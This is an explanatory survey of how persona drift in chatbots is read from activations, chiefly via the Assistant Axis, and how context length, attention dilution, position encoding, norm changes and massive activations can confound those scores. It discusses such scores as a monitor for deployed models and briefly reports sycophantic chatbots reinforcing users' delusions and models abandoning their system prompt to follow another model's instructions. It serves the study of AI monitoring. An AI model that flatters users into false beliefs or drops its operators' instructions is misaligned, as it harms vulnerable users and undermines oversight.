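# Length and position effects in activation measurements of persona drift

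## How persona drift is read from a model's activations

Persona drift is a gradual change in the character that an AI chatbot shows over a conversation. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, and its developer then trains it further to play one of them, a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likens this further training to choosing one character from an enormous cast and putting it center stage. The model does not always stay in that character, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift as models' tendency to move gradually away from the personality their provider specified.

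Researchers look for persona drift by judging what the model writes or by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. Those who use activations reduce each of the model's turns to one number, a persona score, and track that score through the conversation.

Activations may also change for reasons unrelated to character. A model has far more text in its context at the fiftieth turn than at the first, and the extra length could shift its activations regardless of content. Researchers don't yet know how much apparent persona drift comes from length, and the answer depends on details of how they compute the score.

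### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to each vector (*Curved Inference*, 2025). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In large models, this vector can have tens of thousands of dimensions. "Activation" can refer to several internal quantities, but in persona research it usually means the residual-stream vector at one chosen layer.

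Nearly all current chatbots are transformers, in which two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, while attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and all earlier ones, then adds a mix of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Attention in chatbots uses only the current and earlier tokens, so a token's activation stays the same as the conversation continues, but the activations of later tokens can depend on more text.

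Chat software joins the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the model's replies into one long sequence, with special tokens marking where each speaker begins and ends. When a user sends a thirtieth message, the model processes it as the latest part of a sequence that also contains the previous 29 exchanges.

### Building a persona direction

To find a direction linked to a persona, researchers collect activations from two contrasting sets of responses and subtract one average from the other. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives a small example, for altruism in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response, and had another model rate from 0 to 100 how altruistic the response was. They kept a pair only if the response meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.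 The persona vector at a given layer is then

x = average over pairs of (P − N),

where P is the activation for the altruistic response and N the activation for the other. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions, tends to cancel. The method is not special to personas: *VIAS* (2026) applies the same subtraction to responses that do and do not comply with an organization's values.

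The direction that matters most for persona drift is the Assistant Axis. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built it for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They began with 275 roles, among them editor, jester and ghost. For each role they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses, and used a judge model to filter out those that did not take on the role. Averaging the activations over the remaining response tokens gave them a vector for each role. They also put the same questions to the model with no system prompt, or with one that told it to respond as itself, and averaged those activations too. The Assistant Axis is

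a = (average default-assistant activation) − (average role-playing activation).

It points from role-playing toward the default assistant, so a higher score means a more assistant-like activation.

The responses used to compute the axis were answers to single questions, so both averages came from short contexts, and the effects of length on activations had little chance to influence them. A researcher who applies the axis to the fortieth turn of a conversation is using it well outside the conditions in which it was computed.

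### Scoring a turn

To score a turn, a researcher averages the activations over the tokens of the model's reply and projects the result onto the persona direction. Projection here means taking the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. If h is the averaged activation and v is the persona direction, rescaled to a length of one, then

score = h · v.

The score is the projection of h onto v, which measures how far h extends along v. There is no standard choice of tokens. Lu and colleagues average over the whole reply, whereas *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, records the projection at the last token only, so their scores are not directly comparable.

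The persona score measures a model's activations, not its behavior. The two can drift by different amounts, so it matters which one a study measured. One *ContextEcho* experiment added a vector to the activations of Qwen 3 32B to push a drifted model back along the Assistant Axis. The projection recovered smoothly as the dose increased, but a judge's rating of the visible replies did not recover with it. The correlation between the two was −0.80, over four doses at a single layer.

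### Norm and angle

A standard identity in geometry gives the dot product of two vectors as the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Since v has length one, it drops out:

score = h · v = ‖h‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ = ‖h‖ × cos θ.

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of the activation (its length as a vector), and θ is the angle between the activation and the persona direction. Dividing the score by the norm leaves cos θ, the cosine score, which depends only on the angle.

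A persona score can therefore fall because the norm or the cosine falls. Suppose an early turn has a norm of 100 and a cosine of 0.20, for a score of 20. The figures below are invented examples of a later turn.

| Later turn | Norm | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Activation shrinks by 10%, same angle | 90 | 0.20 | 18 |
| Activation turns away, same norm | 100 | 0.18 | 18 |
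| Activation turns away and grows by 11% | 111 | 0.18 | 20 |

The second and third rows have the same score of 18, so a plot of raw scores would show identical drift in both. In the second row, however, the activation has changed only in length since the start, not in direction.

The last row is harder to interpret. The activation may have turned away from the assistant direction, with a growing norm hiding the change. Or the model may have added a large component at right angles to v that is unrelated to the persona. That would lengthen the activation and lower its cosine while leaving the assistant component unchanged at 20. The cosine score can therefore be misleading too.

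The usual model design does not hold the norm of an activation fixed. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes that in most current models each layer normalizes its own input but adds its output to a residual stream that is never normalized, so the norm grows with depth. This growth does not distort persona scores, because researchers compare turns at the same layer. But the norm can also change between an early turn and a late one, and differences in norm can obscure what a comparison is meant to measure. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) studied two models that handle both text and images. It reports that text activations were about 19 times as long as image activations in one model and about 3 times as long in the other, and the researchers rescaled every activation to unit length before comparing the two types.

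### The average that all text shares

A change in norm would matter less if the score contained only persona information. Usually it contains more. Activations do not scatter evenly around zero but sit off to one side, in a direction that nearly all text shares. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write an activation as

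x = αf + b + noise,

where f is the feature of interest, α is its strength and b is the offset common to all activations.

The offset can be large. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared 169 activation vectors for different demographic groups and found a ratio of 0.950, where randomly oriented vectors would give about 0 and vectors with identical directions would give 1. Jorgensen and colleagues showed that the offset can obscure differences between topics. They averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up the words closest to each average. All three lists had "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive" at or near the top. After they subtracted the average for general text, the lists began with words like "enchanted", "humankind" and "exhilar". The size of the offset varies by model, and they found it much smaller, though not zero, in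 Llama 2. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) subtract the average before computing any of the metrics in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, to exclude such effects.

When researchers subtract one average from the other to get the persona direction v, the shared offset b cancels. But b remains in every activation that they later project onto v, and it may not be at right angles to v, so it can affect the score. Suppose that 15 of the 20 points in the example come from b and 5 from anything specific to the conversation. When the activation shrinks by 10%, the score loses 2 points, of which 1.5 come from b. If the gap between the default assistant and a typical role were 4 points, an observer would conclude that the model had gone halfway to role-playing.

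Subtracting the same average from both turns would not fix this, because the scores would become 5 and 3, which is still a drop of 2. The average has to come from ordinary text of the same length, or the rescaling has to happen before the subtraction.

### Splitting an observed change

A generic length effect is a change in activations caused by having more tokens in context, regardless of their content. It has three main suspected causes. First, the norm of the activations may rise or fall as the context grows. Second, attention dilution may weaken the influence of early text such as the system prompt. Attention weights sum to one, so a longer context spreads them over more positions, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that if the model scores all positions alike, the share of attention on a fixed-length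 opening shrinks in inverse proportion to total length. Third, position may matter because the most common method of encoding word order makes attention depend on both the distance between two tokens and their content. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) describes this mixture as a confound.

With these in view, the change in persona score between an early and a late turn is

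observed change = content effect + length effect + interaction + noise.

The content effect is the change in measured drift that the conversation's subject and tone would cause at a fixed length. The length effect is the change that the same number of extra tokens would cause in an ordinary conversation. The interaction is any change that occurs only when the two combine. For instance, emotional pressure from a user might have a larger effect once the system prompt receives little attention. Noise includes the randomness in how a model words its replies.

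Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary chat scores 20 when short and 18 when long, while a distressing one scores 17 when short and 13 when long. Going from the short ordinary chat to the long distressing one lowers the score by 7. Of that drop, 3 points come from content (20 to 17), 2 from length (20 to 18) and 2 from the interaction between them. Measuring the effect of content only in long chats would give 5 (18 to 13), because that difference includes the interaction. A single transcript supplies only two of the four scores, the 20 at its start and the 13 at its end, so the other two have to come from comparison conversations.

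Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, made a similar split for whole activations. They wrote each activation as the sum of a global average, a part that depends on position, a part that depends on the document and a remainder. They compared this to two-way analysis of variance, a standard method for separating two influences. The positional part captures anything that changes on average with the number of preceding tokens. After subtracting the global average, its size relative to the activations was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text but only 0.07 to 0.21 for Llama 2. The positional and document parts were close to perpendicular, which would limit how far position could move a score based on content. They were less so in Llama 2, where the average cosine between them was 0.19 to 0.32, against about 0.05 in GPT-2. These figures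 describe documents, not conversations, but they suggest that the length term could differ considerably between models.

### Why the split matters

Some of the conversations people most want to understand are very long. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which extended chatbot use left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs, and links serious cases to at least 14 deaths. *DelusionEval* (2026) draws on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and its test conversations span 12,591 turns. Lu and colleagues saw persona scores fall in simulated conversations of this kind, and they propose the Assistant Axis as a real-time monitor for deployed models.

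In these transcripts, troubling content increases as the conversation gets longer. If the persona score fell, an auditor might report a change of character that was mostly an effect of length, and the developer might then work on the wrong problem. It would be at least as serious if an auditor who knew that scores tend to fall in long conversations dismissed a real change in a model that was encouraging someone's delusions.

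*Measuring What Persists* (2026), a behavioral study, compared a model's responses at about 4,000, 143,000 and 259,000 tokens of context and at first reported drift with length. A note added in revision attributes the result to the repetitive text used to fill out the longer contexts and withdraws it as evidence of a general effect of length.

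## What transformer design predicts as a conversation grows

The main suspected causes of a generic length effect are attention dilution, position and changes in norm. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of their size and suggests a fourth cause, the averaging that attention performs. The examples below assume that each exchange (a user message and a reply) adds 500 tokens, so 10 exchanges add 5,000 tokens and 100 add 50,000.

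### Attention dilution

An attention head computes a query vector from the current token's activation and a key vector from each earlier token's activation. The dot product of the query and a key is called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into weights by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information it passes on.

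Suppose that one token, perhaps in a system prompt that describes the assistant's character, has a logit that exceeds those of n − 1 equal rivals by a. Its weight is

weight = e^a / (e^a + n − 1).

| Lead in logit (a) | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

The weight reaches one half when the number of rivals equals e^a, which is about 400 for a lead of 6 and 22,000 for a lead of 10. Well beyond that point, doubling the context halves the weight. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads with different leads, so the combined effect should be a gradual decline over the whole conversation.

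To hold the weight at some value w, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the context:

a = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)).

A token that starts with a lead of 6 and a weight of 0.45 needs a lead of 8.3 at 5,000 tokens and 10.6 at 50,000 to keep that weight. The lead cannot grow indefinitely, because the model's finite vocabulary limits how far apart the logits can be. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that attention over the full context must eventually lose its sharpness for this reason.

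Some developers compensate by multiplying all logits by a factor that grows with context length. If the factor is s × ln n, then e^a in the formula becomes n^(sa), and the weight stays at one half or above if sa is at least 1. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that ln n is the right rate. If the factor is too small, attention pulls all the tokens' vectors toward one direction, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. The paper lists the 2023 Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, as designs that use such scaling. The right rate depends on assumptions about the competing tokens. If their logits are independent random draws from a bell curve, it is the square root of ln n. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that no single factor suits every head. Dilution should therefore vary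 between models and between heads of the same model.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small model, based on Qwen3-0.6B, that they had trained to name the one relevant document among many in its context. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The norm of the output shrank by only about 36%, because an average of irrelevant documents had replaced the relevant one. If a system prompt lost influence in this way, an average of whatever else the conversation contained would replace it.

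Position cannot explain the result, since the researchers restarted the position count at each document and kept the query at a fixed position. But many of the added documents were chosen because they resembled a right answer, and the model had trained on only 256 documents at a time. Both factors probably make dilution more severe than in an ordinary chat. Scaling the logits by the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy on the largest collection from 0.2% to more than 16%, although the relevant document still received only 1.9% of that layer's attention.

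### Sinks and relays

The formula assumes that all competing tokens draw equal attention, but in real models one usually draws much more than the rest. Many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a token with little meaning that is often the first in the sequence. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token.

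An attention sink lowers the weight of every other token from the start, but it also slows the decline in those weights as the context grows. Suppose a sink takes 80% of a head's attention at 500 tokens and its logit stays fixed. A system-prompt token whose logit is 6 above those of the other non-sink tokens then starts with a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.45 without the sink. Its weight falls to 0.045 at 5,000 tokens and 0.007 at 50,000. The first tenfold increase in length therefore halves the token's weight, whereas without the sink the weight would fall to a sixth of its starting value.

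In this example, the sink's share of attention falls from 80% to 40% and then to 7%. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also finds weaker sinks in longer inputs. It reports that the first token's value vectors are unusually short, so a head that attends mainly to the sink adds little to the residual stream. As the sink weakens, the head attends more to the rest of the text, and its output could grow even while each token's share of attention shrinks.

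Early text can also reach a late token indirectly. When the model writes its thirtieth reply, it can attend to the twenty-ninth, whose activations already contain information from the system prompt. Take two layers that each average all available tokens equally. The first token's weight in the result is not 1/n but

(1/n) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

At 5,000 tokens, the sum in brackets is about 9, so the first token has about nine times the weight that a single layer would give it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports a bias of this kind in experiments without any position encoding, where models that could attend only to earlier tokens came to favor the start of the sequence. Relays slow dilution but don't stop it, because the weight still falls as n grows. How far the influence of a real system prompt falls therefore has to be measured.

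### Averages that vary less

Attention outputs are weighted averages of value vectors, and an average of many items varies less than an average of a few. If n value vectors are independent and equally weighted, and a given entry has variance σ² in each, that entry has variance σ²/n in their average. Its standard deviation falls as 1/√n, so a context ten times as long cuts the standard deviation by about two thirds.

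*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) proves a version of this for trained attention, where the weights are unequal. The proof assumes a fixed query, tokens drawn independently from one distribution over a finite vocabulary, and value vectors that average to zero. The finite vocabulary bounds the logits, so in a long enough input of N tokens, no single weight can exceed a constant divided by N. The output variance is then at most another constant divided by N.

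They acknowledge that real language breaks these assumptions, because words depend on the words before them, and they tested the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. For each length, they measured the spread of one entry of the attention output across 100 inputs. With random tokens and no position encoding, the spread fell roughly as 1/√N, as the theory predicts. With position encoding, it also fell clearly for both random tokens and real sentences.

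The effect may be weaker in the higher layers. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) derived a similar result for an untrained transformer without position encoding, showing that the variance at the m-th token falls as 1/m. In a trained model, the lowest layer still followed this prediction closely, but the higher layers departed from it. They suggest that the higher layers learn to rely more on meaning than on position.

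The tokens of a conversation also have a subject and a tone in common. If every pair of value vectors has a correlation r, the variance of an equally weighted average is

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.05, the variance falls to 5.2% of σ² by 500 tokens and can never go below 5%. Averaging removes what varies from token to token and keeps what the conversation's tokens share. In this example, nearly all of that reduction happens within the first exchange. The norm of the attention output would also fall at first, then level off at the norm of the shared part.

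Averaging alone would narrow the spread of persona scores across conversations. It would move their mean only if the early context were unlike what came later, as it may be when a system prompt makes up most of it. Even if the mean stays the same, the narrower spread can mislead a researcher who reports drift in standard deviations. A 1-point gap between two kinds of conversation is half a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 2 points, but a full standard deviation if it has shrunk to 1 point.

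### Rotary encoding

Without some encoding of position, a head's logits would not directly reflect the order of the tokens. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a two-dimensional vector, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes a token at position i as rotating by i × θ₁ in the first pair, i × θ₂ in the second, and so on, with the frequencies θ decreasing from pair to pair.

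The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Turning the query by i × θ and the key by j × θ changes that angle by (i − j) × θ, so the tokens' positions affect the logit only through the distance between them. If the query and key vectors are the same before rotation, a query at position 5,050 and a key at 5,040 produce the same logit as a query at position 50 and a key at 40.

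With RoPE, the attention logit between two tokens can rise or fall with distance, because it is a sum of cosines that depend on the content of both tokens. RoPE therefore does not necessarily make heads favor recent text as a conversation grows and its early turns become more distant. *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that RoPE can cause a positional bias without any particular preference for recent or early text.

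### How absolute position leaks through

In practice, a model can distinguish the 50th token from the 100th using more than their relations to other tokens, which should not be possible if logits depended only on distance. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces this positional information to two sources.

One is the softmax denominator. A token at position i attends to itself and everything before it, so the denominator is a sum of i + 1 terms. Even when the logits are a pure function f of distance, the weight is

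weight on token j = e^f(i−j) / (e^f(0) + e^f(1) + … + e^f(i)),

and the bottom line depends on i. How it grows depends on the head. In a head that favors nearby text, so that each term is 0.9 times the one before, the sum is 6.5 after 10 tokens and 9.3 after 25, and it never exceeds 10. Position then makes almost no difference after the first few dozen tokens. In a head that weights all distances equally, the sum grows for as long as the conversation does, which is attention dilution again.

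The other source is the residual stream, and part of this contribution comes from the first token. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. Llama and Mistral models automatically place a special start token there, and its activation was identical across the eight different prompts the researchers tested. Later tokens that attend to this position all receive the same fixed vector.

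To measure leakage, Ruscio and colleagues predicted a head's logits from distance alone, with a separate free parameter for every distance. They then added the two tokens' absolute positions as predictors and recorded how much the share of variance explained increased. Averaged over all heads, the share rose by only 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B. In individual heads, it rose by as much as 0.24.

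The researchers next removed the causal mask, the rule that stops tokens from attending to later ones. This gave every denominator the same number of terms, and leakage fell to 35% of its original value in Llama, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral. They attribute the part that disappeared to the denominator and the rest to the residual stream. The split is approximate, because the models were trained with the mask and removing it changes all their activations. In Llama, replacing the start token with a random one removed 40% of the residual-stream part among the first five positions.

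Leakage in Llama was 0.012 on Wikipedia text and 0.011 to 0.013 on random tokens, so it does not depend on what the text says, as expected of a generic length effect. It was also concentrated at the start. In the three models, the gain was between 0.25 and 0.31 for the first 5 tokens, about 0.03 for the 13th to 25th, and 0.003 for those after the 200th. A system prompt and first user message often total more than 25 tokens, in which case most of the leakage would occur before the model wrote its first reply.

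This inference goes beyond the evidence. The inputs ranged from 56 to 768 tokens, less than two exchanges at the rate assumed here, and the researchers did not test the downstream effects of leakage in the logits. A small effect per token could still add up over 50,000 tokens in heads that attend broadly.

### Norm and normalization

Because each layer normalizes its input, a change in norm may have little effect on later computation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the rule for Llama-type models as

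new h = h + F(√d × h / ‖h‖),

where h is the activation, d is its number of entries and F is an attention or feed-forward block. Dividing by ‖h‖ removes the activation's length, so F receives only its direction.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) conclude in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that a block's computation depends far more on the activation's direction than on its scale. Persona scores do change with scale, because researchers usually project the activation before it is normalized. A 10% fall in norm can therefore lower a score from 20 to 18, as in the earlier example, without changing the next feed-forward block's output for that token.

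The norm still has some effect in later blocks, because the same block output turns a short activation more than a long one. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns an activation of norm 100 by 5.7 degrees, but one of norm 200 by only 2.9 degrees. A large change in norm could therefore alter how far later blocks turn the activation, but a change of a few percent should have very little effect.

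### Massive activations

In a single input, a few tokens have far larger norms than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the largest entry in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations keep almost the same values across inputs, and the model depends on them as constants. Setting four of them to zero ruined its predictions, but replacing them with their average values made almost no difference.

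Their location varies by model. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 they appear only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first period or line break, and LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B have them at various punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". They occur in the middle layers. In Qwen3 14B, which has 80 blocks, they appear at block 14 and disappear at block 79. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's activation in Qwen3-4B grows abruptly in one layer, then keeps nearly the same norm and direction through the middle layers, across different inputs.

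One such token can noticeably affect an average. Ruscio and colleagues measured the first token's norm at about 14 times the usual value in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. If one of 100 tokens has 14 times the norm of the others, it supplies

14 / (14 + 99) = 0.12,

or about 12%, of their summed norm. Suppose that the other 99 tokens have a norm of 100 and a persona score of 20 each. If the large token has a cosine of −0.1 with the persona direction, its own score is −140 and the average falls to 18.4. If the cosine is +0.1, the average rises to 21.2.

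An average over the model's reply excludes the first token of the conversation, and so avoids any massive activation there. But in models that also have massive activations at punctuation marks, the reply itself may contain some. In Mixtral-8x7B, the affected tokens were mostly early in 4,096-token inputs. The first reply in a conversation might therefore include a few of them and the tenth none, which would shift the average score even if the model's character had not changed.

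### What each effect would look like over turns

Position leakage should act early and mostly level off before the first reply ends. Massive activations should also have their effect early, if they are as concentrated near the start in other models as in Mixtral. The effect of averaging should level off within the first few exchanges of a coherent conversation, though it could continue longer if the subject keeps changing.

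Dilution continues slowly, but not at a constant rate per turn. Without a sink, a token with a lead of 6 loses 0.37 of its weight between the 1st exchange and the 10th, and only 0.07 between the 10th and the 100th. A plot of its weight against turn number would show a steep fall followed by a long, shallow tail. Tokens with larger leads lose most of their weight later, which would make the combined curve more even.

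How the norm changes over a conversation depends on which of these effects is causing the change. None of the mechanisms would leave a persona score flat for thirty turns and then make it drop within two or three. A drop like that suggests that the conversation's content caused it, unless the context has just grown longer than the texts the model trained on.

The direction of the change is harder to predict. If a system prompt loses some weight in one head and the rest of the conversation gains it, then the change in that head's contribution to the persona score is

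change = (weight lost) × (score of the rest − score of the system prompt),

where each score is the projection of the value vectors, as the head writes them to the residual stream, onto the persona direction. When the system prompt describes a helpful assistant and the conversation is less assistant-like, the score on the Assistant Axis falls. When the system prompt tells the model to play a pirate and the user asks for help with taxes, the same loss of weight raises it. Nothing in the architecture says which way the position signal or the massive activations point relative to the axis. A shrinking norm moves a score toward zero, so it lowers a positive score and raises a negative one.

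## Measured changes in long inputs, whatever their content

Few researchers have set out to measure generic length effects in chatbots. Most available figures come from work on other problems, such as hallucination, retrieval from long documents and the detection of hacking requests. These figures cover attention and position in some detail but include very little about the norm.

### Attention to the system prompt

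Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of attention dilution in conversations in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. In each round, they also asked one copy a test question and scored its answer with a short program, such as a language detector. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less as the rounds went on, and gradually began to follow the other copy's instructions.

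To look for a cause, they tracked one attention head in the 24th layer of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. They added up the head's attention weights on all the system-prompt tokens. The total stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the total would have fallen steadily with every token, whoever wrote it. The number of turns therefore seems to matter as well as the number of tokens, so a comparison conversation should match both.

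Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own text stays within a narrow range of directions, while a user's text brings in new ones. They prove versions of both claims for a simplified model. If they are right, the drops depend partly on what the user writes, not only on length.

The evidence that dilution caused the change in behavior is weak. It comes from one attention head, in a different model from the one used in the behavioral tests, and the paper acknowledges that it shows only a correlation. The attention total also includes the first position in the input, where many heads have an attention sink, so a weakening sink may account for some of the fall.

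Later work gives more reason to doubt attention weight as a measure of influence. Ruscio and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of four topics a text was about, using the activation at a single position. Accuracy was no better than chance at the positions that drew the most attention. In Mistral-7B, the classifiers were most accurate (about 40%, against 25% for guessing) at positions that drew less than 1% of any head's attention. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* defines a more direct measure. It runs a model on two different prompts followed by the same text, and takes the distance between the two residual streams at each token of that text. Any distance must come from the prompts, since nothing else differs. Applied to two system prompts and one fixed conversation, this measure would show how much of a prompt's effect remains at turn thirty.

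### Drift as the prompt gets longer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, measured activations and attention together while they lengthened a prompt. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and added text over 15 rounds. One series of additions was relevant to the question and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors. The other was irrelevant. They ran six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared each round with the bare question on four measures:

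- Cosine drift is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the activations with and without the added text, at the last token in the final layer.
- Entropy drift is the rise in the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention spreads over more tokens.
- Jensen–Shannon drift is the difference between the two sets of attention weights, from 0 if they are identical to ln 2 (0.693) if they do not overlap.
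- Spearman drift is the rank correlation between the two sets of weights.

They report that all four measures increase and then level off after about five to seven rounds, while hallucinations become more common. In their figures for Qwen 2.5-7B, some measures follow this pattern more closely than others.

| Round | Cosine drift, relevant text | Cosine drift, irrelevant text | Entropy drift, relevant text | Jensen–Shannon drift, relevant text |
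|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.286 | 0.87 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.302 | 1.35 | 0.686 |
| 7 | 0.237 | 0.270 | 1.71 | 0.690 |
| 15 | 0.228 | 0.273 | 2.03 | 0.691 |

Cosine drift is the only one of the four measures that describes activations. Most of it appeared in the first round, and then it fluctuated without a clear trend. This resembles the early change and plateau that averaging in attention would produce. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, however, cosine drift under irrelevant text fell from 0.139 in round 1 to 0.063 in round 9, so the activation moved back toward its starting direction as the prompt grew.

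Entropy drift did not level off. For Qwen 2.5-7B with relevant text, it stays within 0.01 of

0.875 + 0.43 × ln(round)

at every round reported. A logarithm looks flat on a plot after a while but keeps growing, here by about 0.3 each time the number of rounds doubles. Attention dilution would produce this shape, because attention spread evenly over n tokens has an entropy of ln n.

Jensen–Shannon drift was close to its maximum from the first round, probably for reasons that have little to do with content. To compare attention over a short prompt with attention over a long one, Wei and colleagues padded the shorter set of weights with near-zero values. With this padding, the divergence between uniform attention over 20 tokens and uniform attention over 1,000 tokens is 0.644, regardless of content, and it rises to 0.665 for 2,000 tokens. Qwen 2.5-7B and Falcon 3 7B, two unrelated models, have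 the same value to four decimal places at round 7 (0.6897) and again at round 9 (0.6903). Any sufficiently long text would reach this ceiling, although the researchers interpret it as a point at which attention "locks" and hallucinations become hard to correct.

The study has no neutral length-matched baseline, because the relevant text contained deliberate errors and the paper describes the irrelevant text as misleading in one place and as factual but off-topic in another. The hallucination results also need checking, since Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5-1.5B have the same ten figures to four decimal places at rounds 7 and 15, which looks like a copying error. The cosine results show that adding either kind of text turns the final activation, mostly at the start, but they don't show the direction of the turn, which a persona score depends on.

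### Position can be read from activations

If part of the turning depends on position alone, averaging activations over many texts should reveal it, because differences in content cancel out. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, using 32,000 text samples and several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They call the average activation at each position its positional vector. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive positional vectors. By the seventh layer, every position up to the model's limit of 2,048 tokens had a distinctive one.

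Later positions seem to get their positional information from the first few tokens. One test on the version with rotary encoding removed the component of the first four tokens that set each position apart from the average. The positional vectors beyond the 256th token then had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 to their originals. When the content of those four tokens was removed instead, the similarity was 0.997. In a chatbot, the first few tokens usually belong to an opening that every conversation shares, so the position signal may be much the same across conversations.

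Song and Zhong, who split activations into position and context parts, found that the position part in Llama 2 follows a smooth curve through only about nine dimensions. They found a similar curve in another model, BLOOM, when the input was random tokens. A persona score that picked up some of this curve would change gradually, much as it would if the model's character were slowly changing.

 

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that some individual entries of the activation vector rise or fall steadily with token position, and attributes this mainly to the causal mask rather than the position encoding. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026), linear probes recovered little about absolute position from an encoder with rotary position encoding, explaining 6% to 32%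 of the variance depending on the layer. This supports the first paper's explanation, because encoders let tokens attend in both directions and have no causal mask.

Models also encode the order of items in a list. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, gave small models a list of 20 objects and the boxes that held them. A linear probe on the activation at each box identified the box's place in the list 95% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 83% in a model that applied rotary encoding only in layers with a short attention window. A model might encode the turn number in a conversation in a similar way, although a turn number is different from a place in a list.

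The same study suggests that the position signal varies between generations of models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, two of the families for which Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, use rotary encoding in every layer. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 treat their layers differently and relied less on position to look up items in a list. Results about length effects in one generation may therefore not hold for the next.

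All of this applies only up to the length a model trained on. When Dong and colleagues ran their models on 8,192 tokens, four times the trained length, the positional vectors of most versions changed rapidly past the 2,048th token. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) traces the failure of rotary models on overlong inputs to the sink token. On such inputs, length alone could make a persona score drop suddenly, which is the exception noted earlier.

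### Reply length can be read too

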